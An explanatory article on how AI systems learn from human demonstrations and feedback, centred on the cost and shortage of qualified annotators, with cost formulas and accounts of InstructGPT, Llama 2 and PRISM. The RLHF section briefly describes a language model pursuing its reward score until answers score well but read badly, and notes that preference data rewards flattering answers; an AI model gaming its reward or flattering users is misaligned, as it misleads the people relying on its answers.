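# Learning from human demonstrations and feedback: the shortage of qualified people to provide them

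## How machines learn from human demonstrations and feedback

Learning from human demonstrations and feedback is a family of machine-learning methods in which people show a system how to do a task, or judge what it has done, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to fit those demonstrations or judgments. Engineers use these methods when nobody can write a formula for a good result, such as a helpful answer, a faithful summary or a well-cleaned table. Companies train the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude partly this way, and roboticists have used demonstrations for decades.

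Learning from human demonstrations and feedback is human-centred in that the learning signal comes from people who do, use or judge the task. This excludes programmed rewards, such as the score in a video game, and text scraped from the web, whose writers were not teaching anything. The method therefore needs annotators, meaning anyone who produces demonstrations, comparisons, ratings or labels for training. Somebody has to find, instruct and usually pay them.

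### What people supply

For example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) uses posts from the discussion site Reddit. In one, a 20-year-old man writes that he has his first date the next day and that they will cycle to the beach, and he asks for advice.

To give a demonstration, an annotator reads a post and writes a summary of it. To give a rating, the annotator reads a summary written by a model and scores it, for example 5 out of 7. To give a correction, the annotator fixes the faulty words in the model's summary. To make a preference comparison, the annotator reads two summaries of the same post and picks the better one. For a post about a first date at the beach, that might be the summary that mentions the date rather than the one that mentions only the beach.

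A demonstration contains a whole answer and takes the most work, while a comparison contains only a single choice. One annotator's 5 is another's 6, and the same annotator's standards may drift over an afternoon, which makes ratings less reliable even though they seem to hold more information than comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) chose comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* because their impression from running the work was that people gave them more consistently than scores. Their controlled test used a program in place of human judges, so it measured how well the algorithm learned from each kind of feedback, not how consistently people gave it. Comparisons worked much better than scores for simulated robots, but neither was consistently ahead for Atari video games.

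People mix these forms when they can choose. In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) reviewed case studies of interactive machine learning, in which each user action immediately changes the model by a small amount and in one particular respect. The user sees the effect and adjusts. The older routine was slower. In one project, machine-learning specialists grouped protein structures, collected biochemists' complaints about the groups (two proteins that did not belong together, a cluster that was too small), recomputed them and came back for another meeting. Frustrated, the specialists later wrote algorithms that let people explore many groupings in one sitting, which gives biochemists more control over the result.

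Some of the other cases are less encouraging. Thomaz and Breazeal asked people to train a simulated agent to bake a cake by giving it rewards, and told them they could not tell it which action to take next. People tried to do so anyway by rewarding objects they wanted the agent to pick up, and the agent learned significantly better once the researchers adapted it to use these hints. Kaochar and colleagues let people teach a simulated drone by demonstration, by feedback or by example, and nobody taught by feedback alone. People also gave more praise than blame, which led a common class of learning algorithm to avoid the goal they were teaching. Cakmak and colleagues tried active learning, in which the system chooses the items it asks about so that each label teaches it more. This sped up learning, but the constant questions annoyed the robot's teachers, and some lost track of what they were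 teaching. Amershi and colleagues picked their cases to argue that designers should study users, so their review does not show how common these problems are. The cases are still evidence against the assumption, made in much of the theory, that a person will give a correct label whenever asked.

### Imitation

The simplest use of demonstrations is imitation by supervised learning. For language models the usual name is supervised fine-tuning: the further training of a model, which can already continue a text, on example answers. Given the post and the summary so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training raises the probability of the word that the annotator in fact wrote. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

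L = − Σ log P(next word of the demonstration | post, earlier words of the demonstration)

with the sum running over all the words. A word to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss. At 0.9 it adds 0.11, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. For a robot the same formula applies, with actions in place of words and camera images in place of the post.

Stiennon and colleagues point out that this loss doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and that it teaches the model to reproduce poor demonstrations along with good ones. Errors can also build on each other. In the late 1980s, the neural network ALVINN learned to steer a van from records of human driving. A competent driver stays on the road, so the records didn't show how to get back onto it. DAgger, a later remedy, lets the system act for itself and then asks an expert for the right action in each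 situation it encountered. This works, but it takes more of the expert's time.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds human judgements to the demonstrations. The version that became standard for language models comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT.

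The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers, and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with their answers. That number overstates how much the contractors wrote, because the team assembled several training items from a single contractor's template. The fine-tuned model then produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked between 4 and 9 answers at a time. Each ranking provides many pairwise comparisons, from 6 for 4 answers to 36 for 9.

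These comparisons train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number r. The link between the numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose summary A has a reward of 1.5 and summary B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is 0.37, and the formula gives a probability of 1/1.37, or 73%, that a person will choose A. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, in which case training lowers A's reward and raises B's. Only differences matter, as with Elo ratings in chess, so the scale has no natural zero. The OpenAI team shifted the rewards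 so that the annotators' own demonstrations scored zero on average.

People sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious, but under this formula the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in quality grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one response in ten is random, which caps the predicted probability of a person choosing the better option at 95%, however wide the gap.

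In the last step the language model writes answers to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. No annotator takes part; the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used here carried no human labels at all. But the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model that pursues the score too far can end up with answers that score well and read badly. Training therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward:

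β × log [ P_new(answer) / P_fine-tuned(answer) ]

P_new is the answer's probability under the model being trained, and P_fine-tuned is its probability under the model from the first step. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, an answer that has become a hundred times as likely loses 0.09 points.

OpenAI's annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of cases, and they also preferred those of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. The summarisation experiment compares learning from judgements with imitation more cleanly. Annotators chose a small RLHF model's summaries over the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for an imitation model ten times its size. So a model can surpass the demonstrations it started from. However, the human-written summaries were ones that Reddit users had attached to their own posts, which are not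 hard to beat, and part of the advantage came from length. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, the preference for their RLHF models over the human-written summaries fell by about 5 points.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes current practice as fine-tuning on examples, then training on preferences, then reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (automatic checks, such as comparing an output with a known answer). In this account, other models supply many of the examples and some of the judgements.

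### Who counts as a qualified annotator

A qualified annotator can do or judge the task correctly, follows the instructions, and stays available for the project. Annotators need to stay available because training changes the model, and older comparisons then cover outputs it no longer produces. Researchers therefore want on-policy data, meaning judgements of what the current model does. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, some of their agents for the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the ball in play more or less indefinitely. Their simulated hopping robot made irregular progress because one contractor departed from the labelling schedule.

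For the other two conditions, teams usually test candidates. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists two standard criteria: whether annotators agree with each other on the same item (inter-annotator agreement) and whether they agree with experts. Ouyang and colleagues compared candidates' rankings and flags on sensitive text with their own, and graded candidates' written answers to delicate prompts. They looked for about 75% agreement and a writing score of 6 out of 7, though the final choice was subjective. How much the screening helped is unclear. A second, unscreened group from the same suppliers agreed with one another 77% of the time, against 73% for the screened group, and preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. These results don't show whether the screened group judged better, because annotators who agree with each other may share a mistake.

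Training and supervision may matter more than selection. Ziegler and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), left quality control largely to the labelling company Scale AI, and pairs of its annotators agreed only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), they were choosing among four outputs, so guessing would have given 25%. Stiennon and colleagues, who had seen those results, wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave annotators regular feedback. Their annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time when choosing between two summaries, where guessing gives 50%. That is 54% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement, compared with 17% or 28% in the earlier study. The comparison is rough, because the earlier study measured agreement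 between annotators and the later one measured their agreement with researchers. The researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so there was little room left for improvement.

Judging a task often takes less skill than doing it. Few people could control the joints of a one-legged simulated robot well enough to make it do a backflip, but anyone can see which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano and colleagues taught the robot to do backflips consistently with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. They made the comparisons themselves, so this result does not show how well untrained judges would do. Their standard benchmark tasks provide better evidence, because contractors who knew neither the algorithm nor the simulated environments supplied most of the judgements. On the simulated robot tasks, the human judgements were between half as efficient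 and fully as efficient as error-free judgements from a program, and on one task they worked better than the program's.

Judging loses its advantage over demonstrating when quality is hard to see. In the video game Qbert, the same method failed to clear the first level with human judges, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. A summary can read smoothly but leave out the main point, which only someone who has read the original will notice. Annotators may also judge by the wrong standard. Ziegler and colleagues' annotators liked summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, and the resulting model did well with them but rather poorly with the researchers. In medicine or mathematics, a wrong dose or a gap in a proof can look fine to a person who could not have written the answer, so the judge needs nearly as much knowledge as the demonstrator.

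### From the user's own task to a hired workforce

The first people to teach computers by demonstration were their users. David Canfield Smith's 1975 Stanford dissertation on a system named Pygmalion introduced what researchers later called programming by demonstration, in which a person carries out a task on the computer and the computer generalises the recorded steps into a program. The term spread in the 1980s, and roboticists adopted it. These users demonstrated tasks for their own benefit, so nobody had to recruit them.

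In 2017, Christiano and colleagues hired contractors to compare clips lasting one to two seconds. The contractors received a task description of one or two sentences and spent three to five seconds on each decision. The team used about 700 comparisons for a simulated robot and 5,500 for an Atari game, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. They estimated that five hours of labour at the US minimum wage cost about $36, compared with about $25 for computing, so anyone able to run the experiment could afford the labour.

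Language tasks changed that within a few years. Reading two summaries and the post behind them takes far longer than watching two clips, and the judge has to understand what the writer meant. Ziegler and colleagues noted that they used somewhat more human labour than their label counts show, because the counts exclude quality-control questions and discarded work. Stiennon and colleagues recruited through a freelancing platform and two labelling companies, and InstructGPT later used a screened team. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found no comparable information on how OpenAI hired or prepared annotators for GPT-4 and later work. Lambert, who has built RLHF systems outside the big laboratories, recalls that doubts about the method lasted longest among open research groups, which could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million.

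## Calculations of the human time a method needs

A group can estimate what human teaching will cost before it hires anyone. For one usable label, whether a demonstration, a comparison or a rating, a simple formula is

cost per usable label = F/n + r × t × w × (1 + m) / a

F is the fixed cost of recruiting annotators, training them and building their tools, and n is the number of usable labels the project needs. Each item goes to r annotators, who each spend t hours on it at an hourly wage w. Overhead such as supervision and platform fees adds a fraction m to the wages, and a is the fraction of labels good enough to keep.

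### The price of a label

Suppose a project needs 10,000 comparisons of long answers, with a fixed cost of $30,000, two annotators per item, ten minutes per judgement, 30% overhead and an acceptance rate of 80%. All the values here are illustrative. At $20 an hour, wages are $6.67 per item. Overhead raises this to $8.67, and including the cost of rejected labels raises it to $10.83 per accepted item. The fixed cost adds $3 per item, so the whole project costs about $138,000. If the task needs specialists at $110 an hour, it costs about $626,000.

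| Usable labels | Per label at $20 an hour | Total | Per label at $110 an hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $70.83 | $35,000 | $119.58 | $60,000 |
| 10,000 | $13.83 | $138,000 | $62.58 | $626,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $10.86 | $10.9 million | $59.61 | $59.6 million |

At $20 an hour, a group that needs only 500 labels pays about five times as much per label as the 10,000-label project, because it spreads the fixed cost over fewer labels. At $110 an hour, it pays about twice as much. Growing from 10,000 labels to a million saves 21% per label at the lower wage and only 5% at the higher one. These savings are probably overestimates, since recruiting and training enough people for a million labels would cost more than the same $30,000. Small groups are therefore at a real disadvantage in price per label when labour is cheap. With specialists, the wage is the largest expense at any size,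 and a large company's main advantage is that it can afford to pay it.

Time per judgement matters as much as the wage. If each judgement takes five seconds, as with Christiano and colleagues' video clips, the example's $10.83 per comparison falls to 9 cents, and nearly all of the total cost is fixed. If a specialist needs an hour to check a proof or a long program, the cost per comparison rises to $357.50, and 10,000 comparisons cost about $3.6 million.

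### Paying for every word

The largest calculation covers the text that language models learn from before they receive any demonstrations or feedback. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to hire people to write that text from scratch for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed a writing speed of 30 words a minute and a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries, and left out overhead and rejected work. At those rates, a thousand words cost $2.14. Even so, the text for every model would cost at least ten times as much as training it, counting hardware, energy and, for some models, staff. Their summary gives a range of 10 to 1,000 times, although they report a ratio of 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3.

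This figure is a hypothetical replacement cost, since developers took most of the text from the web and paid little or nothing for it. It doesn't measure the cost of demonstrations or feedback, but it helps explain why developers hire people only for the later stages of training. Of the ten organisations Kandpal and Raffel compared, eight would have owed the writers of their training text more than 10% of a year's revenue, and three would have owed more than a full year's revenue.

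The price per word is almost certainly too low. At this rate, writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, but its publisher invested $32 million in the 15th edition before printing, nearly 400 times as much. The number of words is less certain and may be too high. A developer who had to pay for each word would buy fewer and choose them better, and Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that a model can train on the same text four times with little loss of quality.

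### Several cheap annotators for one expert

In the example above, an expert costs as much per hour as five and a half non-experts. A group short of money might therefore give each item to several cheap annotators and take the majority answer. If each of three annotators is right 70% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

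Five annotators reach 83.7%, nine reach 90.1% and fifteen reach 95.0%. If everyone takes the same time, the fifteen earn $300 in wages for every $110 earned by an expert who is right 95% of the time. The result depends heavily on how accurate each annotator is. Five people who are each right 80% of the time reach 94% together, about as good as that expert and slightly cheaper. Five who are each right 60% of the time reach only 68%.

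All these figures assume that annotators' mistakes are independent, which is false when non-experts lack the same knowledge. Suppose the annotators compare pairs of medical answers, and in a fifth of the pairs the wrong answer is the more fluent one. Each annotator picks the wrong answer in 90% of those pairs but the right answer in 85% of the others, so each is still right 70% of the time overall. The majority of three annotators is now right for only 75.7% of pairs, and adding more annotators cannot raise that above 80%, because the majority is nearly always wrong about the misleading pairs.

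Disagreement between annotators, the usual warning sign, also doesn't work here. All three annotators agree on 73% of the misleading pairs but only 62% of the ordinary ones, so a supervisor who sends disputed pairs to an expert will mostly send the wrong ones.

Shared errors are common in preference data. Lambert lists several: people give too much weight to the opening of an answer, favour longer answers, and like answers that agree with them or flatter them. A team often would not think to cover the last of these in the criteria it gives annotators. Voting can replace an expert when annotators are merely careless or tired, but if they cannot see what is wrong with an answer, someone who can must judge at least some of the items.

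### What it costs to check annotators

The example's overhead of 30% may be too low if experts have to check the work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe an annotator who judges a certain share of items carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. The employer wants to know that share but sees only the labels. For three of the four public preference datasets they examined, an expert would have to check between 100 and 500 labels from each annotator to tell careful people from careless ones fairly reliably. The fourth needed far fewer because its comparisons are mostly clear. In the other three, careful people disagree on many close pairs, so a disagreement with the expert is only weak evidence of carelessness.

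These numbers are for a best case, in which the checker knows what proportion of people would prefer each answer. Liu and colleagues conclude that weekly checks on this scale are infeasible. An employer who could afford them could have the experts annotate the items instead, but would still need to find someone to check the experts' work.

In the earlier example, an annotator at $20 an hour earns $3,333 for 1,000 judgements of ten minutes each. An expert at $110 an hour who spends ten minutes on each of 300 checks earns $5,500, which adds 165% to the wage bill. If the annotator makes 10,000 judgements and the employer runs the 300 checks only once, the checks add 16.5%. Small projects therefore also pay more for quality control relative to annotators' wages, because each annotator needs about the same number of checks whether they stay for a week or a year.

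Liu and colleagues propose a check that needs no expert: showing annotators some items twice and counting how often they repeat their choice. Suppose 70% of careful people would prefer answer A to answer B in every pair. A fully careful annotator then agrees with an equally careful expert 58% of the time, and one who tosses a coin for a fifth of the items agrees 56.4% of the time. Telling the two annotators apart by how often they agree with the expert takes roughly 10,000 checks, with a 5% risk of error in each direction. If careful people repeat their own choices 90% of the time, the two annotators' repeat rates are 90% and 82%, and about 200 repeated items are enough to tell them apart.

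Repeated items catch carelessness but not ignorance, because an annotator who always picks the longer answer will choose the same one each time. They take little enough time for any group to use, but the group still needs a qualified person to find the errors that its annotators share.

In the same model, an employer can offer a bonus to annotators who pass a check, or let pay rise steadily with the share of checked items they pass. With n checked items, the employer's loss from not seeing the annotator's effort directly shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and 1/n under steadily rising pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss to about 44% of its former size under the bonus and 25% under steadily rising pay. These rates hold for large numbers of checks, so they don't establish which contract is better for an employer who can afford only fifty. The model also assumes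 that the employer knows how annotators weigh money against effort, which is unlikely for a group hiring for the first time.

### Longer tasks

Demonstrations of long tasks take longer to record, and the learner may also need more of them. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell calculated how far an imitator can fall behind its expert. Let T be the number of steps in the task and ε the chance that the imitator picks a wrong action in a situation the expert encountered. After a first mistake, the imitator may be somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. A mistake at the first step can cost T steps and one at the last step only one, so the expected total is roughly ε × T²/2. Their bound is

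extra mistakes ≤ T² × ε

With an error rate of one in a thousand steps, an imitator whose mistakes had no further effects would average 0.1 mistakes in a 100-step run. The bound allows up to 10 mistakes in a run of that length and up to 40 in a 200-step run.

DAgger addresses this by having the expert correct the imitator's own attempts. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, add these corrections to all the earlier data, train a new imitator on the whole collection and repeat the cycle. The bound becomes

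extra mistakes ≤ u × T × ε, plus a constant

Here ε is the error rate in the situations the imitators got into, and u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover from the mistake, as a driver can steer back from the edge of the road, u is small. When recovery is impossible, as it is after driving into a ravine, u may be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The number of rounds also grows roughly in proportion to u × T, so the expert has to come back many times.

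This contrast, which shaped the field for over a decade, came partly from how the analysis measured error. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied imitation with the logarithmic loss used to train language models. They assumed that the imitator can represent the expert's behaviour and applies the same rule at every step, and that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Under these conditions the gap grows with T instead of T², and repeated correction gives no further improvement in general. If only final success counts, as in a mathematics problem, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on T.

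Under the older bound, doubling the length of a task requires four times as many demonstrations, each twice as long, so it takes eight times as many hours of expert time. Under the newer bound, it takes four times as many hours, or twice as many if only the final result counts.

People often fail to meet these conditions. They do the same thing differently on different days, and Foster and colleagues found that growth with T² is unavoidable in general for such experts when every step counts. People also make mistakes. Someone who errs at 5% of steps completes a 100-step task without a mistake about once in 170 attempts. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that learning from fixed recordings to perform as well as such an expert would without mistakes can take a number of recordings that grows exponentially with the task's length. If the learner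 can ask the expert about situations the learner itself gets into, the number grows only as a power of the length. The basic version of the proof assumes that the learner knows how often and in what way the expert errs, which is rarely true with a human teacher.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can compound exponentially when actions are continuous quantities, such as the forces or angles a robot uses, even in systems that look harmless. When actions are separate choices, such as words, errors grow at most as a power of the sequence's length. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations can prevent the exponential growth, so it may help if the expert records recoveries from awkward positions as well as clean runs.

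Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* that accumulated error is not the main reason correction can help language models. When their expert was a further-trained version of the student model, fine-tuning on its answers matched its performance on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems, and correction added nothing. When the examples came from a much stronger model or from ready-made solutions, fine-tuning fell well short of the expert. Human experts are probably closer to the second case, since a model may not be able to reproduce the way a person works. But the form of correction that Zhang and colleagues studied requires the expert to give the exact probability of each of the student's answers, which no person can do.

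Whether correction saves expert time depends on how long each answer takes. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, measured the expert's work per situation rather than per complete run. Suppose a run can lose at most 100 points, and one wrong action loses at most 5 if the expert then takes over. Their analysis favours correction if an answer about the learner's situation takes well under 20 times as long as one step of an ordinary demonstration. On several simulated robot tasks, corrected learners matched or beat plain imitators with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. The expert was a trained program that could answer instantly about any position. A person has to work out what the robot was doing first, and only studies with people can measure how long that takes.

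### Comparisons that go out of date

RLHF also needs annotators again as training proceeds. For the post about a first date at the beach, an early model's summaries may differ mainly in whether they mention the date, and the reward model learns from comparisons that mentioning it is good. After some training, every summary mentions the date, and they differ instead in whether they invent details, such as a picnic. The old comparisons contain little about invented details, so the reward model's scores are unreliable on this point. Correcting them requires new comparisons between the current model's summaries (on-policy comparisons).

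In the cost formula, stale comparisons reduce the share of labels worth keeping. If that share falls from 80% to 40%, the 10,000-label project at $20 an hour costs about $247,000 instead of $138,000. Lambert describes a typical purchase of preference data as weekly batches over about six weeks, with the buyer expecting to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. Written demonstrations are easier to buy because they are used before the model is trained on preferences and don't depend on the model's latest outputs.

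The formula leaves out timing, which is another difficulty for small groups. According to Lambert, data companies plan their workforce weeks or months ahead and give priority to customers with large budgets or influence. A new customer may have to wait for a place in the schedule. If its training software isn't ready when the batches arrive, it pays for judgements of a model it has already replaced.

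The formula also gives a price without accounting for whether enough qualified people are available. The 10,000-label project needs about 4,170 hours of judgement. Forty full-time annotators can finish it in under three weeks. Twenty specialists who can each spare three hours a week need 69 weeks, and by then most of their early comparisons will be out of date. A higher wage shortens this only if it attracts more qualified people or persuades the same twenty to work more hours, and no calculation can establish whether it would.

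## Project accounts of what human data cost

Few records exist of whom project teams hired to provide human data, and only some of them include what the teams paid. Companies usually publish the number of annotators or labels but not the cost.

### OpenAI's contractors

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. The contractors also had to write the first prompts, because customers seldom sent GPT-3 the kind of instructions the team wanted to train on. Most later prompts came from customers trying early InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website, who had been told that the company might train on what they typed. A group without a popular product has to buy or borrow prompts as well as answers.

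For *WebGPT* (2021), a version of GPT-3 that looks up answers on the web, OpenAI hired 10 contractors through Upwork and 46 through Surge AI, a labelling company. Five of the 56 produced about half of the data. Most contractors had at least an undergraduate degree. OpenAI gave them a video, a detailed instruction document and a paid trial of a few hours, and checked their work by hand. The researchers also compared about 100 pairs of answers themselves and had every contractor compare the same pairs, to see how often they agreed.

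So a project of this size may depend on a handful of people. That is encouraging for a small group, which might manage with five good annotators, but the group can't know in advance who they will be. If one of them leaves, the group loses about a fifth of its output.

### Llama 2's million comparisons

Meta bought far more human data for Llama 2, a family of language models it released in July 2023. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators supplied 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 comparisons, about eight times as many comparisons as in OpenAI's public summarisation dataset. The comparisons were also longer, averaging about 800 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the earlier conversation included, against about 370 in OpenAI's dataset.

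The team stopped buying demonstrations fairly early. It had millions of examples from other sources, but a few thousand careful ones from its own vendors gave better results. When it checked 180 examples by hand, the model's answers were often as good as the annotators', so it moved its effort to collecting comparisons. It also found that demonstrations from different vendors could produce markedly different models. Unlike a large buyer, a small one may not be able to afford to try several vendors and keep the best.

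Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a newsletter post about the release, originally estimated the cost of the comparisons at $25 million in one place and $20 million in another. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the post, was then helping to lead RLHF work at the AI company Hugging Face. Within days, he cut the estimate to about $8 million in Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, because he had confused whole conversations with the turns inside them.

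Meta's conversations average 3.9 turns, and on Lambert's reading an annotator chooses between two replies at each turn. If a vendor charges $20 for a four-turn conversation, each comparison costs $5, and 1.4 million comparisons cost about $7 million. Multiplying 1.4 million by $20 gives $28 million, which is too high because it applies the price of a whole conversation to each comparison.

Lambert's numbers don't fit this correction exactly. Dividing $20 million by four gives $5 million, but he added a note to the first post describing the error as a factor of two, which would leave $10 million. He has not published the price per item behind the estimate, so outsiders can't tell what else he adjusted. In 2024, in Interconnects' *Alignment-as-a-service*, he gave a range of $6 million to $10 million. That works out to $4.23 to $7.05 per comparison, roughly half the price in the earlier example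 of a million labels at $20 an hour.

All these figures are extrapolations. In the Latent Space podcast episode *Llama 2*, Lambert said he took Hugging Face's own pilot contract and scaled it up by a factor of 10 or 100. He thought it safe to say only that the cost was on the order of $10 million. Meta may have paid less per item because it bought so many, or more because its annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred an answer and whether the answers were safe, which took extra time.

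The correction also invalidates one podcast host's conclusion, drawn from the first figure, that most of Llama 2's cost was data rather than computing. Lambert still expected the whole project to have cost $20 million to $45 million. At $8 million, the comparisons would be 18% to 40% of that.

Meta tested the reward model it had trained on the comparisons with new pairs of answers judged for helpfulness. The model picked the answer that annotators preferred 63.2% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4, without any training on Meta's comparisons, reached 58.6%, and a reward model from the volunteer project OpenAssistant reached 53.8%. Meta's model reached 80.7% on pairs where annotators had called one answer significantly better. The test favours Meta's model because the test pairs came from the same annotation programme as its training data. Accuracy was still improving with more data,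 so a group with a tenth of the comparisons would probably have had a worse reward model.

### A contract that failed

Hugging Face's purchase of comparisons went badly. Lambert described it in 2024, after leaving the company, in Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*. The contract ran for the usual six weeks and covered outputs of models that Hugging Face was then training. A buyer hopes to see its model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

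The first time Hugging Face's team bought human preference data, it saw no meaningful improvement on its tests. It still had to keep collecting data until the contract ended, using models it had little confidence in. Lambert blames the team's lack of preparation for RLHF rather than the annotators. The company had a vendor and the money to pay it, but it wasn't ready to use each weekly batch to improve the model before the next one arrived.

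Lambert gives no price for this contract, but in his book he puts a smaller one with the same six-week schedule at about $500,000. A vendor that considers $500,000 small has little reason to take a $20,000 job, though the figure is not a formal minimum.

Staff are a further expense. In 2023 Lambert guessed in Interconnects that one to three people could produce a good model by fine-tuning, while RLHF like Meta's needed at least six to ten. Part of the extra work is agreeing with the vendor on long instructions that cover the awkward cases, then reading each batch of data and deciding what to change in the next.

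Small buyers are also in a weak position when something goes wrong. Lambert has heard of several vendors that did not deliver what they had contracted to until the customer threatened legal or financial action. A university group is less likely to have a lawyer at hand or future orders to withhold to back up such a threat. Standard contracts also often forbid the buyer to release the data, which is unworkable for a group that wants to publish a dataset. But vendors often discount the first batches, and they like having well-known research groups as customers, so a good reputation can partly make up for a small budget.

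Vendors themselves are short of annotators in some subjects. Lambert suggested on Latent Space that Llama 2 was weak at programming partly because labelling companies had very few annotators who knew much about code. By 2024, according to Interconnects, buyers had to book work in coding and mathematical reasoning weeks ahead. A larger budget may get a buyer served sooner, but it doesn't shorten the wait for others.

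### A university project and its grant

University researchers can avoid the vendors by recruiting people directly. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. The participants filled in a survey about themselves, then talked with language models about subjects of their choice, including controversial ones. In one month they held 8,011 conversations and scored 68,371 of the models' answers.

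The team paid £9 an hour, and each person's work took 70 minutes on average. In total, that is 1,750 hours and £15,750, or roughly $20,000 at the exchange rate of the time. Each scored answer cost about 23 pence, including pay for time spent on the survey.

PRISM was cheap partly because of the task it gave participants. Kirk and colleagues wanted people's own opinions, so they wrote no guidelines on what makes a good answer, and any English-speaking adult who took the task seriously was qualified. They also told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, partly to make the task easier for participants. A project that needs doctors to check long medical answers can't save money in either of these ways.

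The £15,750 also excludes most of the work. Both stages of the study needed approval from an ethics board and the participants' informed consent, and the researchers checked the conversations for personal details before releasing them. Two of the researchers built the interface that participants used. A public research council supported the doctorate of Hannah Rose Kirk, who worked on all but one of the tasks in the project's list of contributions. Several AI companies gave free access to their models or credit to use them.

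Even so, the team could not recruit everyone it wanted. Prolific could match samples to census data only for Britain and the United States, and needed at least 300 people for each. For other countries the team set up 33 separate studies, but the participants as a whole were still disproportionately white, Western and educated. A smaller study would have cost less but produced less reliable rankings. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the models from the scores of only 100 people at a time, chance strongly affected the order of the top ten.

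The main grant came from Meta, which had invited university researchers to propose uses for Dynabench, its platform for collecting data. Meta offered four to eight awards of $15,000 to $55,000 each, including overhead (the university's charge for buildings and administration). If a university charges the maximum overhead of 40% on top of project costs, the largest award leaves about $39,000 for research. PRISM's payments to participants were about half of that. Meta's *Announcing the winners of the Dynabench data collection and benchmarking platform* describes a rather different project, on helping annotators write examples that improve models efficiently, so the researchers evidently had some freedom to change their plans. They also had grants from two other funders for additional annotation.

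Grants of this kind are too small to pay for a commercial contract. Eight Dynabench awards at the maximum would total $440,000, less than one of Lambert's smaller contracts. Meta's *Large Language Model (LLM) Evaluation Research Grant* was larger, offering $200,000 each to up to four university teams. One such award would cover the earlier example of 10,000 comparisons at $20 an hour ($138,000), but not the same comparisons by specialists ($626,000). The table uses this $200,000 award as a measure, though some public research grants are larger.

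| Project | Annotators | What they produced | Hours or money | Disclosed or estimated | In grants of $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (OpenAI, 2021) | 56 | Demonstrations and at least 13,333 comparisons | – | People disclosed | – |
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | About 40 | Answers to about 13,000 prompts, rankings for 33,000 | – | People and prompts disclosed | – |
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | – | 27,540 demonstrations, 1,418,091 comparisons | About $8 million for the comparisons | Labels disclosed, money estimated by Lambert | 40 |
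| Hugging Face's contract | – | Six weeks of comparisons | – | Length disclosed | – |
| A smaller vendor contract, according to Lambert | – | Six weeks of comparisons | About $500,000 | Estimated from experience | 2.5 |
| PRISM (Oxford and others, 2023) | 1,500 | 68,371 scored answers | 1,750 hours, about $20,000 in pay | Calculated from disclosed pay and average time | 0.1 |

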